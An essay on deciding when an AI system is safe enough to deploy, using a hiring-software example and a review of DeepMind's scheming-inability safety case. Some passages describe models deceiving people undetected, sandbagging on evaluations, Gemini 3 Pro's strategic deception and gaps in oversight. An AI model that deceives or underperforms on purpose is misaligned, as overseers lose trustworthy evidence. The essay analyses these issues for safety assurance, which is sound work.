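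A model that never succeeds in 50 trials could still have a success rate of about 6% on that task, by the 3/n rule. It is even harder to judge whether test results will carry over to deployment, because most of the tests took place in a single session, while a deployed system with a memory may gradually learn about its surroundings.

The reviewers found that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In one of the other three, current models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time, though this may reflect persuasion more than stealth.

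The two reviewers who did this weighing found the process valuable but its output "not directly useful". They also declined to publish probabilities, because these would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. They seem too modest about the output, since a manager can use the three questions without any special training. For our employer they would be:

- **Proxy validity:** Does changing the signs of region in an application measure bias against people from that region? If the employer changes only the address, and the software reacts to the names of local schools, the test misses the bias.
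- **Performance:** Did the software do well? With 368 clean pairs, it did.
- **Transfer:** Will it do as well in use? If the employer plans to add transcripts of telephone interviews next spring, regional turns of phrase may reveal what the altered applications hid.

Suppose the employer is 80% sure of the first answer, 95% sure of the second and 70% sure of the third, each time assuming that the earlier ones are right. Its confidence in the whole argument is then 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 53%. Running many more tests of the same kind might raise the 95% to 99%, but overall confidence would rise to only 55%. Testing some transcripts might raise the 70% to 90%, and overall confidence to 68%. People tend to run more of the tests they already have because that is easy, but here it would hardly help.

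### Arguing against the case

In three counter-cases, the reviewers argued that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause harm. They did not claim that the model would cause harm.

The first challenged the use of tests. A model that can underperform on purpose would already have some of the ability the tests are meant to detect, so a low score alone cannot rule that ability out. The second challenged the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work or who could stop it. Models also work faster than employees, they can produce more than people can read, and many copies may make the same mistake at once.

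The third is perhaps the most useful to a buyer without technical expertise. It argued that testing a product is never enough, because the organisation around it also has to work properly. Someone has to control changes after the tests, protect the test software from interference, and have the authority to halt a release. Our employer can ask its vendor who can halt a release and whether that person has ever done so.

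### How much weight the review deserves

The reviewers found serious gaps in DeepMind's case, but DeepMind deserves credit for making them easy to find. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and commended DeepMind for publishing the tests. DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 doubts they list about the argument's logic, but it had not assessed the risk from those ten or explained why that risk was acceptable. A developer that published a vaguer argument might have received fewer criticisms.

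This openness has limits. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) describes a dispute over the delayed safety report for the same model.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or published it as research, but they judged it by the standard for a release decision. If it was only research, some of their criticisms are rather harsh, because a paper that introduces new tests does not normally come with a hazard log. The September 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google's policy for managing severe risks, supports the view that the case was research, because it described the capability levels for misalignment as illustrative and did not tie them to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

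Google's later use of the argument supports the reviewers' stricter standard. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) repeated that severe harm would require both abilities. Outside evaluators had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google still concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The model had solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, though the report elsewhere gives the number of stealth tests as five. Google still had no explicit risk criteria for this area, but it was relying on the argument to dismiss a worrying finding about a model it was releasing.

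Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in a new version dated 17 April, introduces a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. If a model is below all the framework's capability levels, Google will treat its risk as acceptable, so a test result can now count directly towards a release. A model that reaches the tracked level needs adequate security. Before Google releases it or puts it to high-risk internal use, it must also either have effective safeguards or be very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies.

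The review also has weaknesses. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which corrects for a developer's optimism but can produce minor objections. Bloomfield helped devise Assurance 2.0, so the case's departures from its rules are weaker evidence of a problem than the missing description of the system, which would be a gap under any method. Some of the missing analysis may exist inside Google. Only one team reviewed the case, so nobody knows whether a second would have found the same problems.

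The review also came late. The paper is dated 27 April 2026, almost a year after DeepMind published the case and long after the four months the case was supposed to hold for. Google had released a successor to the model by then. To influence a decision, reviewers would have to start while the developer is still building the model.

DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly. Shah and Farquhar (2026), two members of its safety team, wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind uses the same tests in its risk assessments. They did not mention the review. Some of the work they describe is relevant to the criticisms, though none of it supplies the missing definition of severe harm. DeepMind has helped build monitoring into AI agents that Google uses internally, and it now uses real situations from deployment to test whether models are inclined to sabotage. It had also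 checked Gemini 3 Pro for sandbagging and found no examples, although the model sometimes showed awareness of being in an artificial environment.

### What to ask for, and when to stop

The reviewers recommend that developers supply many kinds of material. A reviewer who doesn't get all of it has to decide whether to continue. A reasonable rule is that an outsider can fill in a missing judgement but not a missing fact about the developer's system.

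| What the developer should supply | What the reviewer should do if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports, and whether the developer relies on the case for it | Stop and ask |
| The exact version, with its tools, memory and safeguards | Stop and ask |
| Who uses it, for which tasks, with what permissions, and who can shut it down | Stop and ask |
| How it ran the tests, what counted as passing and why, and sample records that include failures | Stop before judging the test results |
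| Records showing that human review and other controls worked in this setting | Continue, but give no credit for the controls |
| A definition of the harm | Continue with a published definition, and name it |
| A list of ways in which the system could cause harm | Continue with one's own list |
| How rigorous the case needs to be, and why | Continue, and rate severity, exposure and controllability |
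| The doubts that remain, and why the developer accepts each risk | Continue, but count those doubts as unresolved |
| How long the case holds, and which changes would end it | Continue, and propose a date and conditions |
| Which parts of the argument it considers weakest | Continue with one's own view |

Reviewers should draw up their own list of harms and weak points before reading any list the developer supplies. Otherwise they will tend to check the developer's list and overlook what it omits.

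If the developer keeps some of this evidence confidential, it should state that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument, and show it to a reviewer both sides trust.

The team that reviewed DeepMind's case could not easily ask for missing information, so it spent much of its time filling gaps. With closer contact, it could have rejected the case early and requested the description of the system and DeepMind's full analysis of possible harms. Our employer is in a better position because its vendor wants a sale. It should send the vendor the first four items and wait for the answers before paying anyone to review the case.

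## Deciding when further evidence is no longer needed

Our employer can always pay for another test, another audit or a few more days of a reviewer's time, and would learn something from each. To know when to stop, it has to ask how much the new knowledge would help its decision. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that, for someone who is neutral about risk, the value of information is usually the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain fact before choosing. That benefit is zero if the employer would make the same choice whatever it learned, so a further test is worth its cost only if some possible result would change the decision.

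In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) showed how to calculate the value of a test before running it. You list the results the test could give, find the best choice after each, and work out how much better that choice is than the one you would have made without the test. The value of the test is the average of these improvements, weighted by how likely each result is. Subtracting the cost of the test gives the net gain.

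The engineer Ronald Howard developed the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). He pointed out that under a measure of information based only on probabilities, losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally important if they are equally likely. Someone making a decision also cares about the consequences of each event.

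### Four tests of the hiring software

In this invented example, the employer's gain is still £50,000 (counted here as 1), its loss £450,000 (counted as 9) and its threshold 10%. The employer initially believes there is a 20% chance that the software is unsound. Each test catches 80% of unsound tools and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, and the tests are independent of each other.

Without any test, the employer would refuse the tool, since 20% is above its threshold. Of 100 such tools, 80 would be sound and 20 unsound. In the first test, 76 of the sound tools and 4 of the unsound ones would pass. Of the 80 tools that pass, only 4 (5%) are unsound, so the employer would use a tool that passes. Over the 100 tools, it would gain 76 × 1 and lose 4 × 9, a net gain of 40. The first test is therefore worth 0.40 per tool, or £20,000.

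The employer would already use the software after one pass, so a second test can help only if the software fails it. Of 100 tools that have passed once, 95 are sound and 5 are unsound. On the second test, 4 of the unsound tools and 4.75 of the sound ones fail. Rejecting the unsound tools gains 4 × 9 = 36, and rejecting the sound ones loses 4.75. The net gain is 31.25, or 0.31 per tool. The same method gives the later rows.

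| Test | Chance of unsoundness beforehand | If the software fails | Value of the test | Most that any evidence could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | 0.40 (£20,000) | £40,000 |
| Second, after one pass | 5% | 46% | 0.31 (£15,600) | £22,500 |
| Third, after two passes | 1.1% | 15% | 0.03 (£1,500) | £4,900 |
| Fourth, after three passes | 0.2% | 3.6% | 0 | £1,000 |

The fourth test would tell the employer more about the software. But even if the software failed, the chance that it was unsound would be only about 3.6%, and the employer would go ahead as planned.

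The last column gives the value of perfect information. Howard imagined buying such information from a clairvoyant and used the price as an upper limit on the value of any real test. After three passes, the employer should turn down even an infallible audit if it costs £2,000.

Readers can redo this example using the odds of unsoundness, which are the chance that the software is unsound divided by the chance that it is sound. A pass divides these odds by 4.75 (95% / 20%) and a failure multiplies them by 16 (80% / 5%), so one failure offsets almost two passes.

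### When the calculation misleads

The result depends on the starting belief, which Raiffa and Schlaifer stress because people often overlook it. Once you have a large sample, your earlier opinion may hardly affect what you do, but it greatly affects whether collecting the sample was worthwhile. In our example, a single test can change the decision only if the employer initially puts the chance that the software is unsound between about 0.7% and 35%. If its estimate were lower, it would use the software even after a failure, and if its estimate were higher, it would refuse to use the software even after a pass.

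Valuing tests one at a time can also be a mistake. If the employer starts at 50%, one pass lowers the chance to 17%, which is still too high for the employer to use the software, so a single test is worth nothing on its own. A second pass would lower the chance to 4%, and the employer would then use the software. *The Value of Sequential Information* explains that a first piece of information has extra value when you can get more, because it also helps you decide whether to get more.

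If the system passed three tests and then failed the fourth and fifth, the chance that it is unsound would rise to 37%, and the employer would refuse it. But two failures in a row are so unlikely after three passes that planning for them is worth only about £550. The employer should stop after three tests unless another test costs about £500 or less.

The most serious problem is that the calculation includes only possibilities somebody has thought of. *Value of Information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that decision analysis tends to assume a complete and unbiased model of the situation. A test can look worthless because the employer has left out the fault the test would reveal.

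### A fault that the tests cannot see

Suppose the 20% chance that the tool is unsound includes a 2% chance that it has a flaw but passes the tests as often as a sound tool would. The flaw might be mishandling photographed forms, as in the earlier example. The remaining 18% is the chance that it has a flaw the tests catch 80% of the time, as before.

| Passes in a row | Chance of unsoundness without the blind spot | With it |
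|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Any number | Falls towards 0 | Never below 2.4% |

Repeated passes gradually eliminate the 18 points but don't change the ratio of the 2 points to the 80 points for sound tools. The chance of unsoundness therefore cannot fall below 2 / 82, or 2.4%.

An employer with a threshold of 10% can accept this. But if it also counts what wrongly rejected applicants would lose, as the regulator did earlier, L rises to £4.95 million and the threshold falls to 1%. Three passes would then be enough if the tests had no blind spot. Because they have one, even a thousand passes would not be enough, and an employer that can buy only these tests should not buy any.

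The employer needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose it has already run enough of the usual tests to lower the chance that the tool is unsound to 2.4%, and a test on photographed forms is available that catches 80% of the remaining unsound tools and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. A pass would lower the chance to about 0.5%, and the employer could go ahead. This test is worth about £22,000, while another of the usual tests is worth nothing. The test on photographed forms would not have been enough by itself either, because it does not deal with the other 18 points.

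Howard found a similar effect in an example about a company that bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Knowing the lowest bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide, because the rivals' bid determines whether the company can win. Knowing both is worth slightly more than the sum of the two separate values. An employer should therefore look for evidence that could change the decision, which may not be evidence about what is most uncertain, and should consider combinations of tests as well as single ones.

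Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer with a long list of defeaters should prioritize them by how much each could reduce confidence in the top-level claim or damage the argument's logic, how likely each is to be right, and how much work each would take to resolve.

The 2 points are a guess, and the employer won't learn whether it is a good one by seeing the software pass more of the usual tests. If the blind spot were only half a point, the chance that the software is unsound could fall to about 0.6%, and the more cautious employer could approve it after all. An employer can improve the guess by finding out which faults in similar software got past the usual tests, and by asking an outsider to look for inputs that the tests leave out.

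### Other rules for stopping

Few organisations calculate the value of a test. They tend to stop testing based on criteria that are easier to apply but not directly connected to the decision.

| Stop when... | Why people use it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The checklist is complete | Nobody forgets a known risk | The system has a risk that is not on the list |
| The budget is spent | It limits the cost | The money runs out before the doubt is small enough |
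| Successive reviews find no new defeaters | It shows that the easy discoveries are over | The reviewers all overlook the same things |
| The experts agree | It guards against one person's mistake | They share their sources, or defer to each other |
| The system complies with a standard | It draws on an industry's experience | The standard did not anticipate this system or this use |

In an article for techUK, Synoptix criticises checklists for assuming that a fixed set of controls can cover every model, dataset and use. It also warns about dividing the work between specialist teams. If a security breach introduces bias, the security team may consider the breach resolved without the fairness team ever hearing about it.

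A budget is a reasonable limit on spending, but it doesn't determine what to do when the money runs out. The employer in the example could cap its budget at the value of perfect information, £40,000. It should also decide in advance to refuse the software if the money runs out while the doubt is still above 10%. Otherwise it could easily conclude that it found nothing wrong when in fact it could not afford to look any further.

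Reviews that find nothing new are evidence that further review is unnecessary, but the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the reviewers are. If a review has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, three independent reviews will all miss it 34% of the time. If the reviewers have the same training and read the same documents, they may miss the same flaws, and the figure could be as high as 70%.

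Agreement between experts can also be misleading, especially when it comes from averaging their estimates. Suppose four experts put the chance of unsoundness at 2%, and a fifth, who once worked on a similar product, puts it at 40%. The average is 9.6%, just below the threshold. It would be foolish to approve the software on that basis without asking the fifth expert what she knows. Konrad and colleagues recommend reporting disagreement instead of averaging the estimates, and keeping a named minority report when people cannot agree.

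Where a standard exists and has a long record of preventing accidents, following it may well be better than relying on an employer's own calculation. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI. They suggest it may be clear that the most critical systems will always need maximum effort. This is hard to dispute, but it does not tell anyone when to stop gathering evidence. In the blind-spot example, an employer could put enormous effort into the wrong tests and still be above 1%.

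### How much evidence there is

A probability of 5% may come from a single test or from years of experience. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one conclusion over another, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but it always adds weight. Keynes returned to the idea in his *General Theory*, where he explained that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable" (*Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments*, 1990).

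Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects 2 good applicants out of 100 in tests, and another rejects 20 out of 1,000. The estimated error rate is 2% for both, but the 95% upper bound is about 6% for the first and 3% for the second. If each tool then makes 6 errors in another 100 tests, the first tool's estimated rate doubles to 4%, while the second's rises only to 2.4%. An employer that accepts estimates of up to 3% would now reject the first tool but still accept the second.

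Weight therefore helps predict whether more evidence could change the decision. Similarly, Raiffa and Schlaifer see no meaningful way to call a prior belief vague or definite in general, but they note that one can ask whether a few observations would change it much.

Collecting evidence until it weighs "enough" would be a mistake, though. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, notes that there is no generally accepted way to formalise weight. Any relevant evidence also adds weight, so someone who wants more can always justify another test, even one that is worth nothing, like the fourth test in our example.

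Whoever reports the 5% should say what it is based on, because a manager who knows it comes from one test will be less surprised when it changes.

### What to do when the evidence is not enough

Suppose the more cautious employer has reached 2.4% and cannot get lower with its usual tests. It still has several options, most of which change the decision rather than the evidence.

If the employer refuses the system, it keeps its present way of hiring and loses the chance to save £50,000. Refusing is the right choice if every other option costs more than it is worth.

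The deployer could limit the software to sorting applications by shift or location, without ranking applicants. This would reduce both B and L, but L should fall much more, which raises the threshold.

The employer could add safeguards to reduce L. At 2.4%, the odds are 40 to 1 that the software is sound, so the employer can go ahead if L is less than 40 times B, or £2 million. A recruiter who catches 60% of the wrongful rejections would reduce L from £4.95 million to £1.98 million, which is just enough. But if she costs £10,000 a year, B falls to £40,000 and she has to catch about 68%. The employer would have to test her and the software together to get evidence that she can.

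**A reversible trial** can be worthwhile if the employer can learn from it and stop. Making the trial smaller does not by itself make the software acceptable, because it reduces B and L in the same proportion. Suppose the employer uses the software for one month of the year, with losses building up evenly, and checks every rejection afterwards. On average the month costs about £6,000, because the software is still above the threshold. If the checks have an 80% chance of revealing an unsound tool and never flag a sound one, the remaining 11 months are worth about £22,600, so the trial is worthwhile. Without the checks, the employer takes on the expected £6,000 loss with nothing to offset it. The employer must also be able to reopen rejected applications, or the trial will not be reversible for the applicants.

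The test on photographed forms is worth about £22,000 to the employer, so the employer should buy it if it costs less than that and nothing cheaper will do. If only the developer can supply the evidence, the employer can make buying the system conditional on receiving it.

The employer could combine these by testing photographed forms first, then running a month's trial at one warehouse. Under Konrad and colleagues' proposal, a deployment that fails one of the required conditions can be redesigned and evaluated again.

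### When waiting does harm

Further evidence takes time as well as money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the director of a clinic who must choose between an old drug and a new one. If he measures the benefit in patients cured, he should measure the drawbacks of more experiments in the same way, by their effect on the patients who take part.

Our employer can do this in pounds. After two passes, with the original loss of £450,000 and no blind spot, using the software for a year is worth about £44,500 on average, or £860 a week. The third test is worth £1,500. If it takes two weeks and the employer does not use the software while waiting, the delay costs about £1,700, so the test is not worth running even if it is free. It may still be worth running if recruiters can use the software during those two weeks. The delay also costs much less if it only postpones the savings.

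Delay does more harm when the present situation is already bad. A hospital that misses many cases of sepsis will go on missing them while it evaluates a better alarm. Recruiters who overlook good applicants from one region will go on overlooking them while their employer spends another year on tests. In both cases, the deployer has to compare the system with what people do now, including their mistakes.

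Waiting for more evidence has the same effect as refusing a system that is not yet in use or approving one that is, though people who ask for more time often think of it as neutral. If a regulator receives credible reports that a hiring tool is rejecting people unfairly and only commissions a six-month study, it has in effect permitted six more months of rejections. It could instead restrict the tool during the study and lift the restriction if the study finds no problem.

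None of this weakens the earlier reason to hesitate before an irreversible step.

### Writing the rule down first

In principle, the employer could decide after each result whether to continue testing. Stopping at a convenient moment does not bias the answer if the employer counts every test and updates its probability correctly. But in practice, people who dislike a result find reasons to change the other numbers in the calculation.

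Suppose the software passes the first test and fails the second, so the chance of unsoundness is 46%. The manager, who has already told her boss how much money the software will save, now decides that her £450,000 estimate of the loss was too pessimistic and lowers it to £50,000. This raises the threshold to 50%, and she approves the software. Her new estimate might be right, but she would not have looked for it if the software had passed, and nobody can tell from the paperwork whether she was correcting a mistake or making an excuse. An opponent of the software could do the reverse and raise the estimate to £50 million after three passes.

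For this reason the employer should fix B, L, its starting belief, the tests and the action that follows each result before anyone sees the results. It should also set a date for the decision and say what happens if the evidence is incomplete by then. If later information changes the likely loss, a person with no stake in the purchase should approve the new figure, and the employer should keep the old one on record.

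If each test costs £2,000 and causes no delay, the rule for the four-test example could be this short:

- Run up to two tests, and stop at the first failure.
- If the software passes both, use it until December.
- If it fails either, keep the present method of hiring and ask the vendor to explain the failure.
- Do not buy a third test, because it would be worth only £1,500.
- Decide by 31 March. If the results are not in by then, keep the present method.

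## Checking that the person who decides understands enough

Suppose the hiring software passes its tests, and the rule the employer wrote in advance is to use it until December. A manager still has to sign the approval, and she may have read only the file's summary. Even if the audit, the tests and the safety case are all good, she may not know that the tests covered only typed applications.

Barrett and colleagues note that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that this may no longer be true, because organisations want faster decisions and AI can produce a fluent, consistent case that nobody has thought through. He borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on people learning to program with AI, who can end up with working code they don't understand well enough to fix. He acknowledges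 that this evidence comes from programming, so it shows only that the same could happen with safety cases.

The manager may not notice the gaps in her own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people thought they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets until they had to explain, step by step, how one works. Somebody therefore has to ask the manager to explain the file, because asking whether she understands it is of little use.

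### Is "safe enough" a claim to know something?

When the manager signs a statement that the software is safe enough, she could be reporting a belief or claiming knowledge. A report of belief only has to be sincere, and many of the people who accepted the Nimrod's safety case sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe. Since job applicants and colleagues will rely on her signature, it seems fair to treat it as a claim to knowledge, which has to be true and rest on good reasons.

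People can know whether a system is "safe enough", even though how much harm to accept is a matter of opinion. Once the employer has decided that it can accept fewer than 1 wrongful rejection in 100, whether the software achieves this is a question of fact.

The person who decides also does not have to be certain. We say people know when the last train leaves, even though the timetable may be wrong. A safety case can support this kind of fallible knowledge, and nobody can offer anything stronger for an AI system.

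A true belief held for good reasons can still fall short of knowledge, as the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed in 1963. Suppose the auditor tested last year's version of the software by mistake, and this year's version happens to be safe too. The manager has a good reason to believe the software is safe, but she is right by luck. One common remedy is to require that the belief come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. This suits a regulator, who can examine the process on the day of the decision but may have to wait years to find out whether the software was safe.

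The manager needs to understand why the software is safe enough, not just know that it is. If a trustworthy statistician correctly tells her that it is safe enough for warehouse jobs, she arguably knows it. But if she doesn't understand why, then next spring, when a colleague wants to add transcripts of telephone interviews, she may not realise that the statistician's answer no longer applies.

### What understanding involves

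Bloomfield takes his account of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. On her view, someone who understands a topic can use what they know about it to draw conclusions, explain things and act. Their beliefs about it support one another, and evidence supports them as a whole. A consistent story without evidence is a delusion, and test results that nobody has organised into an account give no understanding either.

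Elgin compares evidence to a swatch in a fabric catalogue, which shows the cloth's colour and texture because it has them itself. The swatch can't show how the cloth will look after ten years. In the same way, 368 typed applications don't show how the software treats photographs of paper forms.

Elgin (2004) argued in *True Enough* that science relies on models and idealisations that are not literally true but are "true enough to serve their epistemic purposes". She calls these "felicitous falsehoods", and in her later book, also called *True Enough* (2017), she treats them as central to scientific understanding. Scientists expect to replace current models with better ones, but not to do without models. A review of *True Enough* gives the example of astronomers who calculate the motion of the planets as if each planet were a single point.

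Safety cases contain many such simplifications. The 3/n rule, for example, treats every test as independent, which is roughly true for applications from many different sources but not for a batch built on a few agencies' templates.

Philosophers disagree about whether the falsehoods themselves provide understanding. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that they are only a means to it. The manager doesn't have to settle this, because on either view she has to know where the simplification stops working.

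Elgin also thinks that understanding is always provisional. People revise their beliefs until these fit each other and the evidence at least as well as any available alternative, and start again when something new doesn't fit. But Bloomfield warns that people who value a consistent account may force a new kind of failure into an old category instead of admitting that they have no category for it.

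### Four things to understand

Barrett and colleagues developed these ideas into a method, which they call provisional. They ask the decision-maker to understand four things:

| What she has to understand | A question for our employer's manager |
|---|---|
| The safety justification: the claims, the argument and the evidence | Why do 368 clean pairs of applications support the claim? |
| The system in its setting | What happens to an application between its arrival and the rejection letter? |
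| The decision: its purpose, and what follows if it is wrong | Who suffers if the software is unsound, and can we put it right? |
| The framing: why the employer is making this decision and not another | Why buy software rather than hire another recruiter? |

If hiring is slow only because warehouse supervisors take a week to confirm interviews, the manager could understand the software perfectly and still spend money on the wrong problem.

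The four also affect each other, so changing one may solve a problem with another. For example, if the employer can't justify letting the software rank applicants, it can change the decision and use the software only to sort them by shift.

### Checking the written account

The method uses two documents. An expert on the system writes the first, the Understanding Basis, which consists of the safety case and the reasons for thinking that the understanding in it is sufficient for this decision. The expert has to check four things about the case:

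- Its parts fit together. The conclusions follow, the terms keep the same meaning throughout, and nothing in one part contradicts another.
- Evidence supports it, and readers can find out where the evidence came from and why they should trust it.
- Its simplifications are true enough for the decision.
- It agrees with what people outside the project know, or else the expert can explain the difference.

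A case can be consistent, and so pass the first check, only because its writers left out awkward facts, played down an expert's dissent or drew the system's boundary where it suited them. Barrett and colleagues call this pathological coherence and check for it too. Our employer's file would contain fewer contradictions if it described the software but not the recruiters who use it, but it would also be less useful.

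The outside comparison is the least familiar of the four to safety engineers, and in the trial described below it revealed problems the team had missed. For the hiring software, the expert might read a few court cases about discrimination by human recruiters and ask whether the software could discriminate in any of the same ways.

### The decision-maker's own statement

The manager writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement. In it she claims to understand enough to make this decision on the basis of the written account, and supports the claim by showing that she can do five things.

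| Ability | A test for our employer's manager |
|---|---|
| Reason | With the file closed, work out why a single failure in 368 pairs would have stopped the purchase |
| Explain | Describe the case to a warehouse supervisor, who then has to repeat it correctly |
| Predict | Say what would happen if the employer had been only 20% sure of the software before the tests, and not 50% |
| Challenge | Find an error that a colleague has planted in the file |
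| Revise | The vendor will replace the model in October. Say what the employer must do to keep using the software |

The employer's figure of at most 3.5% for the chance of unsoundness depends on the starting belief of 50%. With a starting belief of 20%, the same clean tests would give a figure of up to 12.5%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the employer could not yet go ahead. A manager who answers that nothing would change, because the software passed every test, has not understood the argument. She does not need to do the arithmetic herself, as long as she realises that the starting belief matters and asks someone for the new figure.

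Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict will be particularly important to test. That seems right, because a fluent speaker can get through an explanation by repeating phrases from the summary, but would find it harder to bluff a prediction about a change the summary doesn't mention.

These tests slow people down on purpose, which Bloomfield calls "designed friction". He also suggests asking people to defend the case without AI tools, and giving them plausible but flawed AI output to see whether they notice the flaws.

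No manager can reconstruct every part of a large case, and the method does not require it. Instead, she marks how she grasps each part. "Direct grasp" means she can explain and defend it herself. "Warranted deference" means she can't, but she knows what role it plays in the case and can give good reasons for trusting the people who do understand it, rather than just hoping they are right.

She also records any unease about the case, even if she can't say what is wrong. One participant in the trial was wary because the argument looked so complete, and suspected that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand before they do. The method requires somebody to investigate such unease. If it remains afterwards, it becomes a defeater, and if it goes away, she records that too.

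### Writing down what one does not understand

The statement includes a register of gaps. For each item the manager makes two separate judgements: how well she grasps it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully), and whether her decision depends on grasping it. Three entries for the hiring software might look like this:

| Item | Her grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
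|---|---|---|---|
| How the model turns a CV into a score | Its role only | No, only the result matters, and the employer has tested that | Records the gap and leaves it |
| The calculation that gives 3.5% | Its role only | Yes | Defers to a statistician who has no stake in the purchase, after a second one has checked the work |
| Whether the recruiter has time to read every rejection before Christmas | Partially | Yes | Withholds approval until someone has timed a busy week |

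Barrett and colleagues call a gap that doesn't affect the decision "felicitous ignorance". With the register, the manager can admit to such a gap without embarrassment and spend her time on the recruiter instead of a course about neural networks. If a gap affects the decision, she has to close it, defer to someone and state her reasons, or not decide.

The third column is the hardest to fill in, because she has to know something about an item to tell that it doesn't matter. She might write "No" beside the program that converts paper forms into text because she thinks it is a detail, even though that is where the software fails. Someone who knows the system should review every "No".

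She also can't list a gap she is unaware of. To find some of these gaps, the method borrows from HAZOP, in which engineers look for hazards in chemical plants by applying a fixed set of words to each part of the design. The manager applies words such as "partial" or "assumed" to each claim. "Assumed" might lead her to ask whether anyone has confirmed that the recruiter will read the rejections at all.

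### The trial at RobotCorp

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker that wanted a coding agent. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy spent 12 weeks on the project, playing the expert and the decision-maker. Their research leader and Bloomfield, who devised the method, supported them.

They hoped to save work by building on Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not suit a customer. The case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, whereas RobotCorp would receive the model without Google's reviewers or monitoring. It also covered only severe harm. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* used a threshold of $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. DeepMind's argument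 also had unresolved defeaters, which are reasons it might fail.

The team could not make a case for general use of the agent, so it widened its definition of the system to include how RobotCorp develops software, how the company learns from mistakes, and the surroundings its robots work in. The team could then rely on protections outside the model, such as physical limits on a robot's movement that bad code could not override. RobotCorp had not built or tested most of these controls, so the team also narrowed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. By then the decision-maker was the head of product development instead of the chief executive. Unlike a deployment, this decision would be easy to reverse.

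The checks on the written account exposed several weaknesses:

- The case still used DeepMind's argument to support a claim about robot code, although the team described that argument elsewhere as flawed. The team now expects to remove it.
- The team examined four simplifications taken over from DeepMind, such as treating human stealth as equivalent to a model's. None was true enough. Three lacked evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.
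- The team compared the case with British government guidance on employees who harm their own organisation. It had not considered that an agent might influence RobotCorp's staff, or help an outsider to get into its systems.

The register also showed more basic gaps before the meeting. The team member who wrote the entries about the decision did not understand at all where the 1 in 10,000 target came from or what would be lost by declining or delaying deployment, yet thought the decision depended on both. The team was also proposing to spend money on controls without having compared their cost with the agent's expected benefit. Under the method's rules, the head of product development was not ready to approve the spending until someone filled these gaps or he could defer to someone who had.

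### Safety cases for components

Other deployers will share RobotCorp's difficulty with DeepMind's case. A company that builds a model into its own product needs an argument about the model that still holds when it is used outside the developer's company.

Other industries have documents for this. The supplier of an electronic brake controller may not know which car the part will go into, so under ISO 26262 the supplier can develop it as a "safety element out of context" and state its assumptions about how the part will be used. The car maker then has to check that its car satisfies those assumptions. IEC 61508 has a similar document, the safety manual, and the European railway standard EN 50129 has safety application conditions.

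Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply a component safety case with each frontier model. It would state the conditions under which the developer's claim holds, what the deployer must do to meet them, how the model is known to fail, and how someone could attack it. It would also give test results that help deployers judge how capable an opponent their controls must withstand, since the opponent may be the model itself. Each safety case would cover one identified version of the model, so that deployers know when to check again.

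What a component case can promise depends on the kind of argument behind it:

| Argument | What the developer claims | Use to a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm, whatever its surroundings | Very useful, but harder to sustain as models become more capable |
| Control | Safeguards around the model would prevent the harm | Holds only if the deployer has equivalent safeguards |
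| Alignment | The model would not try to cause the harm | Useful in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues know of no such case |

DeepMind presented its argument as one about inability, but Barrett and colleagues think it was really about control, because it assumed Google's oversight. A customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight, so every deployer has to design its own controls and prove that they work. That was hard even for a team with safety engineers, and a housing association or a small recruiter would have little chance of doing it.

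The recommendation would help, but deployers should read the conditions carefully. A developer could list so many that no customer meets them all, and then blame the customer for any accident. For our employer, a good component case might cover only one version of the model and only typed text, and require a person to read every rejection. The employer could check these three conditions in an afternoon. A condition that it must "use the model responsibly" would be worthless because it is too vague to check.

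### What the trial did not test

Barrett and colleagues devised more than 30 tests of understanding. They report that the tests cover all five abilities on all four subjects, though a test of how the decision-maker would revise the safety justification was still missing. Nobody took the tests, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish a manager who understands from one who has merely prepared well.

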